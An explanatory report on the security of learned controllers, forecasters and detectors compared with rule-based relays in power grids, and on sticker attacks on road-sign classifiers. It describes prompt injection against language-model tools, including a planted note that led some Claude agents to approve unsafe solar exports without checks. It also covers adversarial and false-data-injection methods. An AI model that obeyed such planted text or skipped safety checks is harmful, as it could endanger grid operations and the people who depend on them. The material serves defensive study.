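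A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time, because it keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases. An incomplete verifier saves time by calculating a range guaranteed to contain the output, but the range may be too wide to give an answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results, which gives 2x₁, so the true output lies between −2 and 2. The crudest method records only that each intermediate result lies between −2 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. If the safety limit were 3, the network would be safe but the method could not prove it. More careful methods track how the two results depend on each other, but they use more memory.

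Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) call verification "an open problem" in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but the test problems include neural networks for power grids, with up to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. These networks predict generator settings, and the verifier has to show that quantities such as line loads and voltages stay within tolerable limits when demand varies around a known pattern. A controller with 136 inputs is thus within the range on which verifiers are tested. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

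The verifiers also make mistakes. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition gave wrong verdicts or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid example. One tool, which relies on sampling and does not guarantee sound results, accounted for 55 of the 62 cases. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that made a network break its specification on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. A dishonest supplier could exploit such differences. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine that runs them. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

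A proof about the neural network also doesn't cover how the grid responds to the network's output. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that automatic methods can analyse a neural network together with its physical surroundings, but usually only over a limited period, and that they slow down sharply as the system grows. The time limit matters less for a controller that acts at most four times than for one that runs continuously.

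Rule-based automation has a similar problem, because an engineer can list everything a relay will do and still not know what effect it will have. In Vermont, where many customers have their own generation, power sometimes flows backwards along local lines. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) explains that a relay with a fixed threshold can then disconnect generation when it was meant to shed load, which makes the shortage worse.

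Engineers can also avoid verifying the whole network by surrounding it with rules that they can check. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a safety check that runs outside the learned part while the grid is operating. Justin and Paternain's design already has a simple limit of this kind, which prevents the controller from cutting more than 20 per cent of the load at any of the seven sites, whatever the network outputs. The controller could still cut too little, but an operator could reduce that risk by keeping the old relays as a backup, set to act at a slightly lower frequency.

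All of this works less well for models that interpret images. An engineer can write down what a safe line load is, but nobody has a formula that identifies every picture of a stop sign. The competition's traffic-sign problems therefore test only whether a network gives the same answer when each pixel of a particular photograph changes by a small amount. They don't cover changes such as a sticker or a patch of glare.

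### Training data as a target

Engineers set a relay's threshold after studying the grid and its generators. Later measurements do not alter the threshold, so an attacker has to reach the relay or its settings file to change it. The learned controller depends on much more data. Justin and Paternain generated 9,950 operating states, about a third of them unsafe, and used them to train both the controller and the second model, which classifies states as safe or unsafe. If an attacker relabelled some of the unsafe states as safe, the second model would learn to classify them as safe. Its output feeds into the controller's score, so the controller would learn to stop shedding load too early.

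Collecting the data creates a further risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use a central store of operational data to plan an attack tailored to the plant. They add that normally short-lived readings, such as voltages and pressures, may persist in a model trained on them.

But attackers can also target the relay's settings file, which is easier to exploit. Changing the threshold from 59.5 to 55 hertz would effectively disable the relay, whereas poisoning a model takes many altered records and some luck. Engineers also rely on past data to design conventional systems, as Britain's old reserve table and the poisoned controllers of control theory show. Simulated training data are relatively easy to protect because engineers can rerun the simulator and compare the results.

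Damage is harder to notice in a learned system than in a rule-based one. An engineer who reads "55 hertz" in a settings file can see that it is wrong, but it is difficult to trace a neural network's bad decision back to the training records that caused it.

### Data and instructions in one channel

Prompt injection affects systems built around a language model, such as California's tool for reviewing outage requests, where a contractor could type an instruction into a comment field. It does not affect the relay or the learned controller, because neither reads text.

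Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form that asks for, say, a name. If the software pastes this directly into a database command, the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the database a command with a blank in it. The database fixes the command's meaning before filling the blank, so it can only treat whatever the attacker types as a name.

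The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the most likely next token. It has no separate slot for data. Developers can make attacks less likely to work by marking the outsider's text or training the model to prioritise their own instructions. Filters that block known phrases are weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main cause of both indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking,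 in which a user gets a model to ignore its own restrictions.

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they have to assume that the trick will sometimes work and use conventional software outside the model to limit what it can achieve. One such limit, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the outage example, a contractor's comment could then trigger only what the contractor could already do.

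This limits the actions an attacker can trigger, but it does not make the model's advice reliable. A planted instruction might still lead the tool to describe a risky outage as harmless, and a busy reviewer might accept the description. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### Repairing a flaw

If a relay trips too early, engineers can lower its threshold from 59.5 to 59.3 hertz, and they know that only readings between those two numbers will give a different result.

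A neural network has no line of code that corresponds to a particular mistake. To correct one, engineers have to change the training data or the way the training procedure scores actions, then retrain the network, which may change any of its answers. When Justin and Paternain raised the weight given to safety in the score from 1 to 20, the share of unsafe cases that the controller made safe rose from 77 to 92 per cent in full simulation, but the controller also cut about 30 per cent more load. The overall share does not show whether the new version fails in some cases that the earlier one handled well, so engineers would have to repeat their tests. If the flaw came from poisoned data, retraining on the same records could bring it back.

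Retraining can nevertheless be quick. It took Justin and Paternain less than 50 minutes when they used a learned model to assess safety, but more than five days with full simulation. A utility may have to wait months for a planned outage before it can update a relay or PLC, and manufacturers no longer support some of the oldest devices. An operator can also restore an earlier version of a model, or add an outside rule that blocks the harmful action while engineers look for the cause. A learned system may therefore be faster to change than a rule-based one, but engineers will know less about the change's other effects.

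### Telling an attack from an error

A technician can test a relay by feeding it a known frequency. If a relay set to trip at 59.4 hertz does not trip at that frequency, it is broken or someone has tampered with it. A learned controller sometimes fails even when nobody has interfered with it, so a failure on its own is weak evidence of tampering.

Engineers could struggle to notice an attack that makes a learned controller fail more often. Suppose a controller normally fails in 8 per cent of emergencies, and an attacker raises the figure to 12 per cent. Using a standard statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, engineers would need data from about 320 emergencies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Emergencies that require load shedding are rare, so on most grids collecting that much data could take longer than the controller's working life. Engineers might also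 attribute a gradual decline to drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as the grid changes and the training data become outdated.

Missing data can produce misleading results too. Justin and Paternain compared five types of model for judging safety after removing the readings from a quarter of the grid's nodes. One type classified 99 per cent of the controller's results as safe, compared with 84 per cent in full simulation. The results from another type, which takes the grid's layout into account, hardly changed and stayed close to the simulation. The effect of missing data therefore depends heavily on the type of model.

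Staff can also check a model for tampering without waiting for an emergency, provided the model does not update itself. They can compare its file with a stored fingerprint, or run it on a fixed set of inputs and see whether the answers have changed. These checks detect later tampering, but not false inputs or a backdoor that was already there on delivery.

Attackers have also disguised damage to rule-based equipment as ordinary failure. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the programs in the Siemens controllers of uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. This altered the centrifuges' speed while operators' screens showed normal readings. Centrifuges break down fairly often, so staff had reason to suspect faulty parts. The controllers had an exact specification, but it was no use while nobody compared it with the running program.

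### Shared models and suppliers

If ten utilities each use a model that fails in a given emergency with a probability of 1 in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten run the same model and face the same kind of input, that chance could be close to 1 in 100. An attacker who finds an input that makes the model fail at one utility could use it against the other nine, and an attacker who tampers with the supplier's update would reach all ten. Buying from different suppliers only partly solves the problem, because an altered input that makes one network fail often does the same to others trained on similar data. Driverless taxis share this risk because they run the same software across a fleet, and fleet-wide stoppages have occurred.

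Conventional automation is also concentrated. A handful of manufacturers supply most protective relays, and grid operators coordinate relay thresholds across a region. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, because of an ordinary programming error. But a shared supplier can spend more on testing than a small utility could, and can correct a flaw for all its customers at once.

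Whether an attack on one customer works on another depends on how much their systems differ. Utilities with the same brand of relay usually choose their own settings and program their own logic, so an attack on one may need adjusting for another. Customers of a hosted model, however, may share every parameter. A supplier could add variation by training a separate model for each grid, but would lose some of the savings that made the shared model attractive.

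### Links into closed networks

A frequency relay can measure everything it needs at its own terminals, so it would keep working if someone cut every data cable in the substation. The learned controller needs readings from across the grid, and each link that carries them gives an attacker another place to alter or block data. CISA and ASD's ACSC are especially concerned about AI products that create new connections to the internet. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may not function without such a connection.

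Whether a system needs network links depends more on its task than on whether it is learned. A rule-based scheme that uses readings from many places needs the same links as a learned one, and state estimation has needed them for decades. A small trained model can run inside a controller with no outside connection. Where a model only has to analyse data, the agencies recommend pushing the data out of the OT network without giving the model a permanent way back in. This one-way link is suitable for forecasting maintenance, but not for a controller that has to send commands back to the breakers.

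Isolating a network from the internet also does not fully protect it. Stuxnet is thought to have reached the network at Natanz, which had no direct internet connection, on USB drives.

### Time to intervene

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. This is also true of the relay, which can disconnect customers in a fraction of a second and which engineers value for that speed.

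The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time operators may have to respond to a grid failure. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of technical factors. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, the remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spanish operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they switched it by hand and could not connect all of it in time.

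Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was excessive voltage, which cutting off customers does not fix. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, likewise reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The rules worked as written, but their designers had not intended them for this situation. A learned controller would not necessarily have done better, since its training data might not have included such an event either.

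Engineers can work out in advance the most harm a fast controller could do, provided its outputs have fixed limits. A relay that controls 5 per cent of the load can wrongly disconnect at most 5 per cent. The learned controller could wrongly disconnect up to 20 per cent at each of seven sites, possibly in response to a single set of false readings. Speed is more dangerous in the learned controller because it controls more equipment.

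### Weaknesses of rule-based systems

Much of the conventional equipment is easier to attack than any learned model. Many industrial protocols, the formats in which control devices exchange messages, date from a time when engineers assumed that everyone on the network was trustworthy. Modbus, which appeared in 1979 and is still common, has no way in its basic form to check who sent a command. A device that receives a correctly formatted instruction to open a valve will open it, so an attacker who can send it commands does not need to fool a neural network. Secure versions of several protocols exist, but installing them means replacing or upgrading equipment that may have decades of service left.

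Fixed logic is also predictable. Anyone who obtains a relay's settings can tell, for example, that it will trip at 59.4 hertz but not at 59.6. Stuxnet's creators used such knowledge to tailor it to one configuration of equipment, and it did little on other systems. They could do this because a controller's program responds the same way every time. A trained network usually does too, so an attacker who steals its parameters can rehearse an attack just as well. The learned system has an advantage here only while its parameters stay secret or its inputs are hard to predict.

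A rule that suits ordinary faults can help an attacker. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a 14-node grid in which the attacker links a measurement in one place to a control in another, so that small disturbances grow. Disconnecting the same load stopped one attack but made another worse. They then trained a model with about 600,000 parameters to predict, from ten seconds of readings, whether cutting a given load would help. When the model labelled a cut as stabilising, it was right 95 per cent of the time, although it missed about a third of the cuts that would have worked. About 77 per cent of the cuts in the test cases would not have stabilised the grid, so choosing a load without such help would usually have failed. However, the simulated attacker did not try to fool the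 model. All the researchers were affiliated with the company whose software produced the data.

Learned systems can also compare sensors with one another. A relay with a single frequency input will trip if an attacker feeds it a false reading, but a model that reads many sensors can flag a value that conflicts with neighbouring ones. Some developers also train controllers to resist false data. *DRL2FC* (2024) describes one for the system that continually adjusts generators to hold the frequency steady. However, fixed rules can cross-check sensors too, as state estimation does, and a learned check adds a model that attackers can try to evade.

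Finally, a model can do only limited harm if it has no authority to act. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23 per cent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, and operators preferred software to advise them rather than make critical decisions. People and conventional protection systems can therefore still catch a false forecast before it affects the breakers. Human review becomes a weaker safeguard if staff accept the advice without checking it, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may also lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Human review also does not help with load shedding, where nobody has time to consider advice.

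Replacing a relay with a learned controller therefore does not necessarily make a grid less secure. But operators usually add learned models to old equipment and keep its protocols and controllers, so an attacker can exploit either the old weaknesses or the new ones. Adding a model improves security only if it stops more attacks than it makes possible, and engineers have to establish this for each system.

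### Differences of kind and of degree

In the table, a difference of kind is one that remains even when engineers build both systems well. A difference of degree is one where rule-based automation has the same weakness to a greater or lesser extent, and which is worse depends on the design of the particular system.

| Property | Rule-based relay | Learned system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every case | Engineers can test every reading, though not every effect on the grid | Verifiers can attempt small controllers; nobody can fully specify what an image model should recognise | Degree for small controllers, kind for image models |
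| Training data as a target | Design studies use data, and the settings file is an easy target | More data to protect, and damage is harder to trace | Degree |
| Data and instructions in one channel | Conventional software can separate them | A language model cannot reliably separate them; other learned models do not take instructions as text | Kind, for language models only |
| Repairing a flaw | Slow to install, but engineers know which responses change | Sometimes quick, but any response may change | Kind |
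| Telling an attack from an error | A failed test points to a fault or tampering, if someone runs the test | Some failures are normal, so a small increase is hard to notice | Degree |
| Shared models and suppliers | Few manufacturers, but settings and logic often differ | Customers may share every parameter | Degree |
| Links into closed networks | None needed for a local relay, many for state estimation | Many for a grid-wide controller, none for a small local model | Degree, and it depends on the task |
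| Time to intervene | Acts faster than people can | Also acts faster than people can, often with authority over more equipment | Degree |

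## Simulated attacks on learned models in power grids

Grid operators do not let researchers falsify readings on a live network, so researchers test attacks in simulation. A typical experiment combines a published model of a grid, software that calculates how power flows through it, and a learned model trained on the results. The researchers decide what the attacker can read and change, alter the learned model's inputs accordingly, and measure the effect.

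### Forecasts of demand

An attacker may be able to distort a demand forecast without entering the grid operator's network, because many forecasts use temperature predictions from outside weather services. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) simulated such an attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict Switzerland's hourly electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and weather forecasts for major Swiss cities. The attacker could change each temperature by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2.2 degrees Celsius) and did not know the neural networks' parameters.

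Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that did not require access to the forecasting model's parameters. In one, the attacker trained a substitute network on historical data and used it to calculate the false temperatures. In the other, the attacker sent trial inputs to the real model and watched how its output changed. The average forecasting error rose from about 1.6 per cent to between 9 and 13 per cent. The substitute was trained on exactly the same records as its target, which favoured the attacker, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using other data could weaken the attack.

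Weather forecasts are often wrong by a few degrees, but these errors partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose errors that all push a demand forecast the same way. Suppose the demand forecast depends on 24 temperatures, and a change of 1 degree in any of them changes the forecast by 10 megawatts. If each temperature is wrong by 4 degrees in a random direction, the typical total error is 4 × 10 × √24, or about 200 megawatts. An attacker who chooses the direction of every error can move the forecast by 4 × 10 × 24, or 960 megawatts.

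This arithmetic applies to any formula with many inputs, including a conventional statistical forecast. Chen and colleagues compared only neural networks, so their experiment does not show whether learned forecasts are easier to mislead than conventional ones.

### From a false forecast to a power cut

If a forecast is too high, the operator pays for generators it does not need. If it is too low, too few generators will be running. The table shows an illustrative grid where actual demand is 9,000 megawatts. The operator schedules enough generation to meet the forecast plus a 3 per cent reserve, the figure Chen and colleagues used. The reserve is a percentage of the forecast, so a low forecast also shrinks the reserve.

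| Forecast | Forecast demand (MW) | Scheduled capacity (MW) | Spare capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9,000 | 9,270 | 270 |
| 2 per cent low | 8,820 | 9,085 | 85 |
| 2.9 per cent low | 8,739 | 9,001 | 1 |
| 5 per cent low | 8,550 | 8,807 | −193 |
| 10 per cent low | 8,100 | 8,343 | −657 |

The reserve runs out when the forecast is too low by 1 − 1/1.03, or about 2.9 per cent. Customers notice nothing if the error is smaller, but the operator has less protection against other problems. If the forecast is 2 per cent too low, the failure of a 200-megawatt generator would cause a shortage that the full reserve would have prevented. If it is 5 per cent too low, the operator must find another 193 megawatts or disconnect about 2 per cent of demand.

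In Chen and colleagues' simulation, seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts supplied the country. During ten weeks of attacks that lowered the demand forecast, the operator had to shed load on 19 or 22 of the 70 days, depending on the method. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. On at least 60 of the 70 days, the running generators could not change their output quickly enough to follow demand.

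These figures probably overstate the danger, because the simulated operator chose its generators a day ahead and could not start others later. Real operators update their forecasts during the day, as ERCOT does every hour. They can also start fast-starting gas plants, import power or pay large customers to use less. To cause a power cut, an attacker would have to distort the later forecasts as well, or exhaust these options.

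Later work covers more kinds of attack. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) considers an attacker who blocks some inputs instead of altering them, and calculates which missing inputs would do the most damage. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent studies have shown that small input changes also degrade forecasts of renewable generation. Overestimating solar output has the same effect on scheduling as underestimating demand, because in both cases the operator expects to need less from other power stations.

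Electricity price forecasts are another possible target. In the August 2026 *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, from a task force of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues warn that errors from corrupted weather feeds or meter data could spread into bids and schedules. They add that automated market decisions may happen too quickly for an operator to review.

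### Why image attacks work badly on grid data

Grid researchers have also built learned detectors to catch false measurements that pass the residual test. An attacker then has to evade the detector as well as the test.

Early attacks on these detectors used methods from image recognition. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards a wrong answer, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small for a person to see can add up to a large effect on the model's output.

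Grid readings, by contrast, have to agree with one another. In the toy grid with three lines, the power on line A–R must equal the power on B–R plus the power on A–B. The attacker hid an overload there by reporting 5, 3 and 2. Suppose a learned detector still flags these readings, and the attacker uses the image method to alter them, lowering the first by 0.6 and raising the other two by 0.6. The readings would no longer add up, and the residual would rise from 0 to 1.04. That is above the threshold of 1, so the change meant to evade the learned detector would trigger the older residual alarm.

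Larger grids also restrict attackers. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) uses a linear model of a 14-node grid with 54 readings. Those readings can change in only 13 independent directions without affecting the residual, and changes in the other 41 make an attack visible. An attack method designed for images that ignores this structure will usually change the residual.

Zografopoulos and colleagues compare attacks on an image classifier with attacks on a detector of false grid data. Stronger changes to the image quickly made the attack more successful, while the picture hardly looked different. Against the grid detector, the success rate stayed low while the residual rose steadily, and the conventional test caught the false readings before the attack became effective.

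Researchers have since designed attacks that take false data able to pass the residual test and adjust them to fool the learned detector too. But the adjusted readings must still do harm. To hide the overload in the toy grid, the attacker has to report less than the safe limit of 6 units on line A–R. Suppose the detector, given the line's recent history, flags any reading below 6.5. Readings of 6.5, 3 and 3.5 would obey the laws of power flow and pass the detector, but staff would still see that the line was overloaded, so the attack would fail.

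Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a score for this loss, the change of attack intensity, which is close to 1 when the adjusted data keep most of the original attack's effect. In the studies they review, attacks that fooled the detector more often generally had lower scores, so a high evasion rate alone is weak evidence of danger.

The consequences also depend on what the detector replaced. If an operator adds a learned detector but keeps the residual test, an attacker who fools the detector leaves the operator with the protection it had before. The operator is worse off than before only if staff have relaxed other checks because they trust the detector.

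### Generative and distilled attacks

Several groups tried to reduce this conflict in 2026 with generative models, which learn from examples to produce similar data. The most ambitious test is in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026). It uses a 300-node grid with sensors at 87 nodes and a year of demand data from PJM, a large US grid operator. The attacker controls between 9 and all 87 of the sensor sites and has their past readings, but has no wiring data or access to the detectors. The attacker's model therefore has to learn from those readings roughly how power and voltage vary together.

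The generated readings evaded ten learned detectors 84 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the best of seven other attacks. They also passed a standard residual test 83 per cent of the time. The detectors' training data included examples of all eight attacks, so unfamiliarity with the new one does not explain their failure. Islam and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of normal readings. With hourly data, that is more than one false alarm a day, and an operator who wanted fewer would have to accept weaker detection.

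Detectors that checked the readings against the laws of power flow did much better against most of the attacks. The best one missed about 11 per cent of attacks across all eight methods, but 74 per cent of those made by the new method. Adding these checks therefore does not help much once the attacker's model has also learned some physics.

Islam and colleagues measured harm by adding up the size of the error in estimated demand at every node, which came to 22 per cent of total demand. If total demand were 1,000 megawatts, the control room might see 111 megawatts too much in some places and 111 too little in others. The total would still look right, but operators could misjudge which lines were close to their limits. The 22 per cent figure measures the error in demand estimates, not how many lines overload or how many customers lose power.

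Razzaque and Hira compared 20 generative models on smaller grids, mainly to produce training examples for detectors. On the 14-node grid, every model's attacks passed the residual test at least 87 per cent of the time. Attackers with less wiring data were easier to catch. On a 30-node grid, routine rescaling of the data made the false readings inconsistent with the physics, and the pass rate fell from about 55 per cent to below 2 per cent. Razzaque and Hira raised it to 100 per cent with a correction that needs the complete wiring table.

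Ren and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to avoid probing the control room's detector. The attacker trains a copy of the detector on local readings and the detector's intercepted past outputs. The attacker then sabotages power lines, blocks readings from the area and falsifies a limited number of others so that the detector points to the wrong lines. On grids of 30 and 118 nodes, this worked better in eight of ten settings than attacks that could query the detector live.

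This attack partly avoids the trade-off between stealth and harm because the sabotage causes the damage, and the false data are needed only to hide where the sabotage occurred. But the attacker must be able to disconnect lines as well as intercept and alter data.

### Blocked readings and learned controllers

An attacker can also confuse a detector by withholding data, which avoids having to make false readings consistent. In *AdaptoNet*, Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who blocks every reading from a cluster of neighbouring nodes making up 10 per cent of the grid, and trips a line inside the cluster. They used four grids of 30 to 118 nodes to test a neural network that identifies failed lines. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, fell from 89–99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

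Much of this collapse occurred because Elias and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros, which the network could not distinguish from real measurements. A version trained to also receive a list of the missing readings scored above 81 per cent. Control-room staff would also notice that reports from a whole area had stopped arriving.

There is less evidence about reinforcement-learning controllers. Zografopoulos and colleagues say that attacks on autonomous grid control could cause unsafe or destabilising actions, but the experiments they discuss concern detectors. Neither Justin and Paternain nor Tackett and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to fool their load-shedding models.

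An attacker would face different difficulties with a controller than with a detector. A controller that reads sensors directly may act before anyone runs a residual test, so false readings might not have to be consistent. Each action the controller takes also changes the grid, and therefore the next genuine readings, so the attacker may have to keep adjusting the false ones.

### Language-model agents

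Researchers have built many language-model assistants for grid operation but have rarely tested them under attack. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists five, four of which can carry out actions as well as answer questions. One of these is GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The *GridMind* paper describes tests of accuracy, speed and reliability on standard grid models, but no attack.

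Rafy tested a safety check in 500 simulated attacks on a 14-node grid. The proposed actions came from a random generator rather than a language model, and Rafy programmed it to pick an unsafe action with a probability of 84 per cent. The finding that 84 per cent of the proposed actions were unsafe therefore does not measure how often prompt injection works.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports a more direct test, using a simulated local network of 123 nodes with 26 solar installations. The installations' owners ask to export more power, and an agent decides whether to allow it. If they export too much, the voltage exceeds the safety limit of 5 per cent above its normal value. The agent can run state estimation, predict the effect of a request, read household smart meters and try out part of the change. It then approves the request in full or in part, rejects it or refers it to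 a person.

The attacker knows the operator's grid model and controls the data that the solar installations report through their manufacturers' cloud services, but cannot alter the smart meters. In a typical case, the attacker's changes moved no reported voltage by more than about half a per cent. A conventional safety check, which combined state estimation, a residual test and a power-flow calculation, approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests.

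Xia gave the same kind of task to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. None of their decisions caused a violation in 174 unsafe cases with false solar data. They usually checked the meters without being told to, found that the voltage was higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request.

Most of the difference between the agents and the conventional check comes from access to the meters, a second source that the attacker could not reach. The conventional check did not use meter readings, and when Xia built a fixed check that did, it approved only about 3 per cent of unsafe requests. The result therefore does not prove that language models resist false data better than fixed rules do. The agents were also cautious, allowing only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra solar power that would have been safe.

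Xia also tested a simple prompt injection, a note in which the company managing the solar installations said no verification was necessary. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku approved two without reading any meters, Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. With so few cases, Haiku's true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 23 per cent. An attacker might also do better by trying many versions of the note.

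Accidental errors in the operator's records caused slightly more trouble than the note. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases, Haiku caused violations in four of 23 unsafe cases, Sonnet in one and Opus in none. The smart-meter records contained the same wrong labels, so checking the meters helped less.

Few other tests closely resemble this one. Xia reviews earlier work and finds none that corrupts the evidence used by both the agent and its safety check. One benchmark changes the grid's operating conditions but always gives the agent true data. In another study, attackers used long conversations to make teams of language-model operators lose critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room. Grid agents may be vulnerable to similar attacks, but the setting and tools in that study were different.

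### What the simulations leave out

The main experiments differ most in what they let the attacker do.

| Experiment | Test system | What the attacker controls | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Swiss demand, seven generators | Temperature forecasts, within 4 degrees Fahrenheit | Forecast error rises from about 1.6 to 9–13 per cent |
| Islam and colleagues | 300 nodes | Readings at 9 to 87 sensor sites | 84 per cent average evasion of learned detectors |
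| Ren and colleagues | 30 and 118 nodes | Power lines, blocked readings and a limited number of false ones | Beats live-query attacks in eight of ten settings |
| Elias and colleagues | 30 to 118 nodes | One power line and all readings from 10 per cent of nodes | F1 score falls below 12 per cent |
| Xia | 123 nodes, 26 solar installations | Data reported by the installations | Conventional check approves 95 per cent of unsafe requests; agents cause no violations |

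Every simulation starts after the attacker has gained this access, which could be the hardest part of an attack. Even in the easiest case Islam and colleagues tested, the attacker can rewrite readings at nine substations. An intruder with that much access might also be able to open breakers there, which would do more immediate harm than deceiving a detector. Access to a weather feed or a solar manufacturer's cloud seems more realistic for an outsider. Xia notes that researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major solar manufacturers in 2025.

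Most of the simulations also leave out operators, who can telephone a substation, compare forecasts from two suppliers or remember that a line always runs hot on summer afternoons. Operators could also make things worse, for instance by dismissing a real alarm after a week of false ones.

The simulation by Islam and colleagues also omits protection relays. Relays take their own measurements, so false data in the control room do not affect them. If a hidden overload damages a line's insulation or makes the line sag, a relay may disconnect the line before it fails completely. The power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The simulation calculates the grid's state once an hour, so it cannot follow such a sequence, which can take minutes or less.

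A simulation may also use the same equations to run the grid and to judge the result. Rafy's safety check let through no unsafe actions when it used the same grid model as the program that scored it. The check let through 30 per cent of unsafe actions when the lines could carry 20 per cent less than it assumed. Xia reduces this problem by keeping the true grid separate from the operator's imperfect model of it.

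The test grids are also far smaller than real ones. The 14-node grid is a simplified model of part of the US Midwest grid in 1962, while models of the largest interconnected networks have tens of thousands of nodes. Researchers have simulated false data injection on larger systems, but the attacks targeted conventional calculations rather than learned models. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found attacks that overloaded lines on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) included routine checks for equipment failures on a synthetic 2,000-node Texas grid and still found attacks that would overload a line after one further failure.

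A larger grid is not necessarily harder to attack. Elias and colleagues' detector did worst on the largest of their four grids, where its score fell to 0.6 per cent. They attribute this to the effects of a failed line spreading more thinly across a bigger network.

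## Road and laboratory tests on vehicles and traffic signals

Researchers can rent a car and test attacks on it on an empty road, whereas they cannot run such tests on a national power grid. Using real signs, cameras and lasers removes many of the doubts about simulation. But most of these experiments measure an error in one component, such as a sign reader that misses a stop sign. The vehicle may still brake because its map shows a junction, its radar detects crossing traffic, or a person is driving.

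### Stickers on stop signs

Much of the research on altered road signs builds on *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers put black and white stickers, designed to pass as graffiti, on a real stop sign to make a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network did so in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car.

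A pattern that fools a network in one photograph often fails in the next, because the distance, angle and light have changed. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that works across many photographs. In simplified form, they looked for the change δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + P(δ) + the average of J(f(xᵢ + δ), y*) over many photographs xᵢ

J measures how far the network's answer is from y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The term λ‖δ‖ keeps the change small, and P(δ) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To minimise this expression, the researchers needed full access to the network f, which they had trained themselves.

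Their network was also a classifier, which names the sign in an already cropped picture. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool the common detectors of the time, although Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to one detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs had consistently fooled a commercial sign reader in real driving.

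### Tests on production cars

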